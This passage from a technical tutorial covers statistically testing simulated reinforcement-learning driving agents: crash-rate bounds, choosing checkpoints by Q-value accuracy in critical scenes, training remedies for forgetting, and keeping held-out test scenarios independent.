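| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single crash in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. To claim a limit of 1 per cent despite one crash, the tester would have had to plan for about 473 variants. She can't keep adding drives after a crash until the record looks good enough, because the formula is valid only if she fixed the number in advance.

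Twenty variants were enough for the forced-action check because the differences were so large, with 20 crashes after idling and one after braking. They are too few to show that braking is safe, since one crash in 20 is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 22 per cent.

Measuring a crash rate to within a given error usually takes more drives than bounding one near zero. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the approach under the name *statistical model checking*: simulate the policy repeatedly, count how often a property holds, and attach an error bound. One of its examples is Racetrack, a simplified driving task where the policy has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. A formula in *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping agents within safety rules, gives the number of simulated paths. To estimate any probability to within e, with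 a chance of at most δ of being further off,

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

The formula gives 738 drives for an error of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,400 for an error of 1 point. It has to cover crash rates around 50 per cent, where results vary most, so it gives far more drives than a tester needs if she expects no crashes.

The 1 per cent limit is an average over the sampled ranges. If the car always crashes in one corner that makes up 0.5 per cent of those ranges, 300 random variants will miss it 22 per cent of the time. The limit also doesn't cover gaps or speeds outside the ranges, or a scene with an extra car. Before testing, the tester should use the search to remove variants in which no driver could avoid a crash, and report how many she removed.

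Choosing a checkpoint by its results weakens the guarantee. An agent with a true crash rate of 2 per cent has only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing all 300 variants. But if a tester tries 100 checkpoints with that crash rate, each on a separate set of variants, the chance that at least one passes is about 21 per cent, and she might pick that one and claim a rate below 1 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against tuning on the final test's scenarios and recommends that the test use different traffic patterns as well as new random seeds. The tester can choose a checkpoint on one set of variants and then test it once on another.

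Even a properly obtained limit applies only to simulated drivers. Waymo has used simulation to work out whether its cars would have crashed if a safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that such simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have, because people behave unpredictably. This matters much more when the tester uses a clean record as evidence that the car would be safe among human drivers than when she compares returns with Q-values, which the agent learned in the same simulated traffic.

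## What to change when criticality falls

When criticality falls, the tester should use the forced-action rollouts to decide whether to change anything. If the agent now recovers from actions that used to end in a crash, it has become more skilled and she should change nothing. Pushing the curve back up would teach the network that harmless mistakes are disasters. If the actions are as dangerous as before and only the estimates have changed, the agent has forgotten something, and she can either go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the training.

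Returning to an earlier checkpoint takes less work than changing the training, since the checkpoint already exists. It is enough if the network will not learn any further and at least one checkpoint both drives well and has accurate estimates. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would probably forget again. If criticality disappears before the agent has learned to drive well, no checkpoint will meet both conditions, and the training has to change.

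### Choosing a checkpoint

A workable rule puts driving first and uses criticality to decide between checkpoints that drive equally well:

1. In ordinary test drives, find the checkpoint with the highest average reward and keep every other checkpoint whose reward is too close to tell apart from it.
2. Let these drive from variants of the critical scenes, and drop any that crash clearly more often than the best.
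3. For the rest, compare the network's estimate of what one random action would cost with the cost measured by forced actions. Choose the checkpoint with the smallest error.
4. Repeat the reward and crash tests for that checkpoint on new drives, and report only the new results.

The table shows four checkpoints of an invented run, each with 100 ordinary drives and 300 drives from critical scenes.

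| Training step | Average reward | Crashes in 300 critical drives | Estimated cost of a random action | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 27.0 | 9 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| 30,000 | 29.6 | 2 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| 40,000 | 30.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| 50,000 | 30.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

If the reward of a single drive has a standard deviation of 8, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.1. The last three checkpoints are therefore tied on reward, and they are also tied on crashes. The rule selects the checkpoint at step 30,000, whose estimates are nearly right.

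Step 3 uses the error rather than the height of the curve because overestimating the safe actions also raises the curve. A single weighted score would be even worse because its weights would depend on the arbitrary scale of the rewards.

Choosing a checkpoint by reward alone mostly selects for luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each average reward has a standard error of 0.8, the one with the highest average will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Real differences between neighbouring checkpoints can also be large. Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, tested a driving agent at five stages of training on intersections it had never seen. In the densest traffic, its success rates at the five stages were 50, 37, 51, 51 and 56 per cent.

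Step 4 guards against reporting a lucky result. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) retrained a driving program called SparseDrive for five passes through their data. They kept the checkpoint from the second pass because its results in simulated drives peaked there and then got worse. They don't describe using separate drives to choose the checkpoint, so their reported collision rate of 28.2 per cent is probably a little too low. If the 2,000 drives per checkpoint were independent, luck would account for only about one percentage point. The drives were 100 repeats of each of 20 set-ups, so the error is larger, but hardly large enough to explain the fall from 52.7 per cent.

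### Changing the training

Changing the exploration schedule is the only remedy with published results on criticality itself. The others have reduced crashes or raised success rates, but no one seems to have tracked the spread of an agent's Q-values over training when testing them.

| Remedy | What it changes | What published tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or reward-dependent exploration | How often the agent takes bad actions | Criticality, with five runs per schedule |
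| Keeping dangerous experience | How often the network trains on it | Crashes, in combination with other changes |
| Learned penalty for approaching danger | The training target | Catastrophes and reward |
| Restarts from failure states | Where episodes begin | Success rate and reward |
| Training on critical scenarios | The traffic the agent meets | Crashes and success rate |

**Exploration.** A higher minimum for ε keeps adding new examples of bad actions to the replay buffer. In the earlier estimate, a competent agent took a bad action once in 12,500 steps at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 it would do so once in 1,250 steps, which would spoil about 3 per cent of 40-second training drives. Test drives would not be spoiled in this way because they have no random actions.

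There is little evidence that exploring for longer helps. Criticality mostly lasted under the adaptive schedule of Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues, but that schedule didn't always increase exploration, so their result can't settle the question. A tester could find out by training groups of agents that differ only in their minimum ε and counting how many in each group keep their criticality.

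**Keeping dangerous experience.** A second replay buffer can permanently store steps from dangerous situations. Old examples stay usable because a crash has the same consequences whichever policy caused it, and the current network recalculates the target for non-fatal steps. The second buffer also keeps these steps from becoming too rare in training batches. If relevant crashes make up 0.2 per cent of all experience, only about one batch of 32 steps in sixteen contains one. Reserving an eighth of each batch for steps from the second buffer guarantees four.

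*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used such a buffer to train a simulated car to turn left across traffic. An adversary could falsify the car's observations in up to five of the 30 steps of each drive, and half of every training batch came from the falsified steps. Under the mildest attack, the car crashed in 3.7 per cent of drives, compared with 31.8 per cent for the best of six other methods. In undisturbed traffic, it drove more slowly than the others, at 11.0 metres per second compared with 12.6 to 13.0.

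The buffer may not explain the improvement, because Wei and colleagues also added a constraint that stops the policy from reacting very differently to true and falsified observations, and they didn't test the buffer alone. Lipton and colleagues oversampled catastrophes without other changes and saw no improvement.

The tester should also sort steps by situation, before the outcome is known, as Wei and colleagues did, and keep the cases where the agent avoided a crash along with the crashes. Sorting by outcome can distort the learned values. Suppose an action returns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise ends in a crash worth 0, so that its true value is 9. If she stores crashes separately and samples each one nine times as often as each success, the network will learn a value of 5. The criticality curve might then look healthy because the network undervalues actions that are usually safe.

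The *intrinsic fear* method of Lipton and colleagues penalizes the agent using a second network, which learns to estimate F(s), the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the method puts the states within that radius in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. The danger buffer keeps its old states, and the fear network trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer. The method subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's usual training target, where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

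In Adventure Seeker, the hill-climbing game where an ordinary DQN kept falling off, agents with this penalty eventually stopped falling. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short radius kept failing because their fear network reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked far better. On the Atari game Seaquest, the penalty raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

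The penalty can make a car too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear network, the average reward per step falls by at most λ times the share of time that the best policy spends near danger. If that share is a tenth, as it might be in dense traffic, the loss with λ = 0.5 is at most 0.05 per step, which is tolerable. With λ = 40, the value for Adventure Seeker, the limit is 4, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. Early random driving also fills the danger buffer with situations that a competent driver handles easily. If an episode ends in a crash after ten steps, a radius of five labels half of it dangerous.

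The penalty may not preserve criticality even where it prevents crashes. The network computes a penalised target only for actions in its replay buffer. If the buffer no longer contains any idling behind a slow car, the estimate for idling can drift up as before. The penalty takes effect once the agent starts to idle there, ideally early enough to correct the estimate without a crash.

**Restarts from failure states.** The simulator can also start training episodes in situations that the agent handles badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller et al., 2024) presents a version called RARE, which stores selected states during training and regularly measures how well the current policy does from each. It gives priority to states with high *regret*, the gap between the best result so far from nearby states and the current result.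 Regret soon becomes low for states from which no policy can do well, so the agent doesn't waste time on crashes it can't avoid.

On one map of the Racetrack driving task, RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary DQN. It beat the DQN on two of the three maps in the main comparison and roughly matched it on the third. These averages leave out agents that never reached the goal in training, so they overstate what a user could expect from a single run. Gros and colleagues always include the normal starting states in training, since an agent trained only on emergencies could forget how to do the original task.

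Regret would rise if the agent began to crash where it used to survive. It wouldn't rise if the agent's forgetting hadn't yet affected its driving, because the evaluation follows the policy and the policy still brakes. A tester could instead prioritize scenes where the forced-action results differ most from the network's estimates.

She could also make the first action after each restart random. If one in ten 40-step episodes starts this way in a scene with four bad actions, the agent takes a bad action there about once every 500 steps. That is 25 times as often as at ε = 0.01, without any extra randomness on empty roads. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on criticality, but it targets the suspected cause more directly than a global exploration schedule. However, picking the scenes requires rollouts. Fifty stored states with 20 ten-second drives each take up to 10,000 decisions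 per evaluation, a fifth of a 50,000-step training run.

### Training on critical scenarios

Some researchers have recently built dangerous traffic scenarios and added them directly to training. Theocharous and colleagues took ordinary recorded drives, inserted a vehicle on a collision course and computed a path that avoided it. They retrained two driving programs on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes, and tested them on a benchmark with a different rendering system.

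SparseDrive's collision rate nearly halved. Theocharous and colleagues had also added evasive paths to the list it chooses from. Adding the paths without retraining raised the collision rate from 52.7 to 57.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the training. The other program, UniAD, improved only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent and became slightly worse in head-on encounters. Yet on new critical scenes, its planned path three seconds ahead went from 16.8 metres off the reference path to 2.0. The researchers suspect that UniAD lacked ready-made evasive paths, but they didn't test that.

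Both programs learn by copying a given path and have no Q-values. A copied path contains the right response but no information about how much worse the wrong ones would have been, so this training alone wouldn't correct the estimates that criticality depends on. A DQN would have to try the wrong actions in such scenes, or train on stored examples of them. As with these two programs, the tester should judge a remedy by letting the car drive, and check ordinary traffic afterwards, where SparseDrive's path error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

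Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, come closer to the highway test. They trained a DQN driver in highway-env against a single adversary car that had learned to hit it, then trained a new adversary against the improved driver, and so on for five rounds. When the driver faced only the newest adversary, it lost what it had learned against the earlier ones.

| Adversary | Crash rate right after training against it | Crash rate after round five |
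|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 29% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 61% |
| 4 | 17% | 58% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

Drawing opponents evenly from all rounds worked better, cutting the average crash rate over the five adversaries from 64 to 38 per cent. Favouring the strongest opponents didn't help (56 per cent before, 58 after), and the driver trained that way crashed in 92 per cent of drives against the second adversary. Each figure comes from 100 drives, and each method produced its own adversaries, so the methods didn't face the same test. The 38 per cent was also measured against cars the driver had trained with. Still, the pattern suggests that a tester who adds critical scenes to training should keep using the old ones too.

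Automatic curricula can drop scenes that the agent has mastered, which are the ones worth keeping if the agent forgets. The curriculum by Abouelazm and colleagues generates intersection scenes, keeps those where the agent's value estimates are most often too low, and makes small changes to them. It gives some priority to scenes that the agent hasn't practised for a while, but mastered scenes can still drop out of the store altogether. On unseen intersections in the densest traffic, agents trained with it succeeded in 56 per cent of drives, against 35 per cent with random scenes and 16 per cent with a fixed set. The agent learns a policy directly, so this result is not about Q-values.

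### Keeping the test independent

Any of these remedies can spoil the criticality test. Once the network trains on the hand-made scenes, a high curve may only mean that it has memorised four arrangements of cars. If the tester uses the scenes to choose a checkpoint, she will favour one that happens to do well on them. A penalty can raise the curve by changing what the Q-values measure. In the example where braking is worth 19 and a crash 0.2, subtracting 5 for a crash raises the variance from about 57 to 91, though the agent may have learned nothing new about the road.

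The tester therefore needs two sets of scenarios, both built and checked before training. She can use the *development scenarios* for anything, including deciding when to restart training and which checkpoint to choose. The *held-out scenarios* must not influence any of these decisions. After choosing a checkpoint, she can score the saved checkpoints on the held-out scenarios to plot a complete criticality curve. She then also creates *fresh variants* of both sets, with new gaps and speeds, and runs the forced-action check on them.

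| Development scenarios | Fresh variants of them | Held-out scenarios | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The agent's knowledge extends beyond the scenes used in development |
| Accurate | Accurate | Wrong | It has learned these particular dangers |
| Accurate | Wrong | Wrong | It has memorised the exact scenes |

"Accurate" here means that the estimated costs of the actions match the measured ones.

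The development and held-out sets should contain different dangers. If one has a scene with a 15-metre gap and the other has the same scene with an 18-metre gap, the second scene is only a variant of the first. Theocharous and colleagues kept all scenarios made from one recorded drive on the same side of the split for this reason. A tester might develop on slower cars ahead with a blocked lane, and hold out a car cutting in and a following car that makes braking dangerous. If she uses restarts, she should also remove stored states that match the held-out descriptions, or the software may train on them without her noticing.

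A held-out scene can serve this purpose only once. If the agent fails there and the tester changes the training in response, the scene becomes part of the development set. The tester then needs a new scene for the next agent, so it is worth building a few more at the outset than the first test requires.
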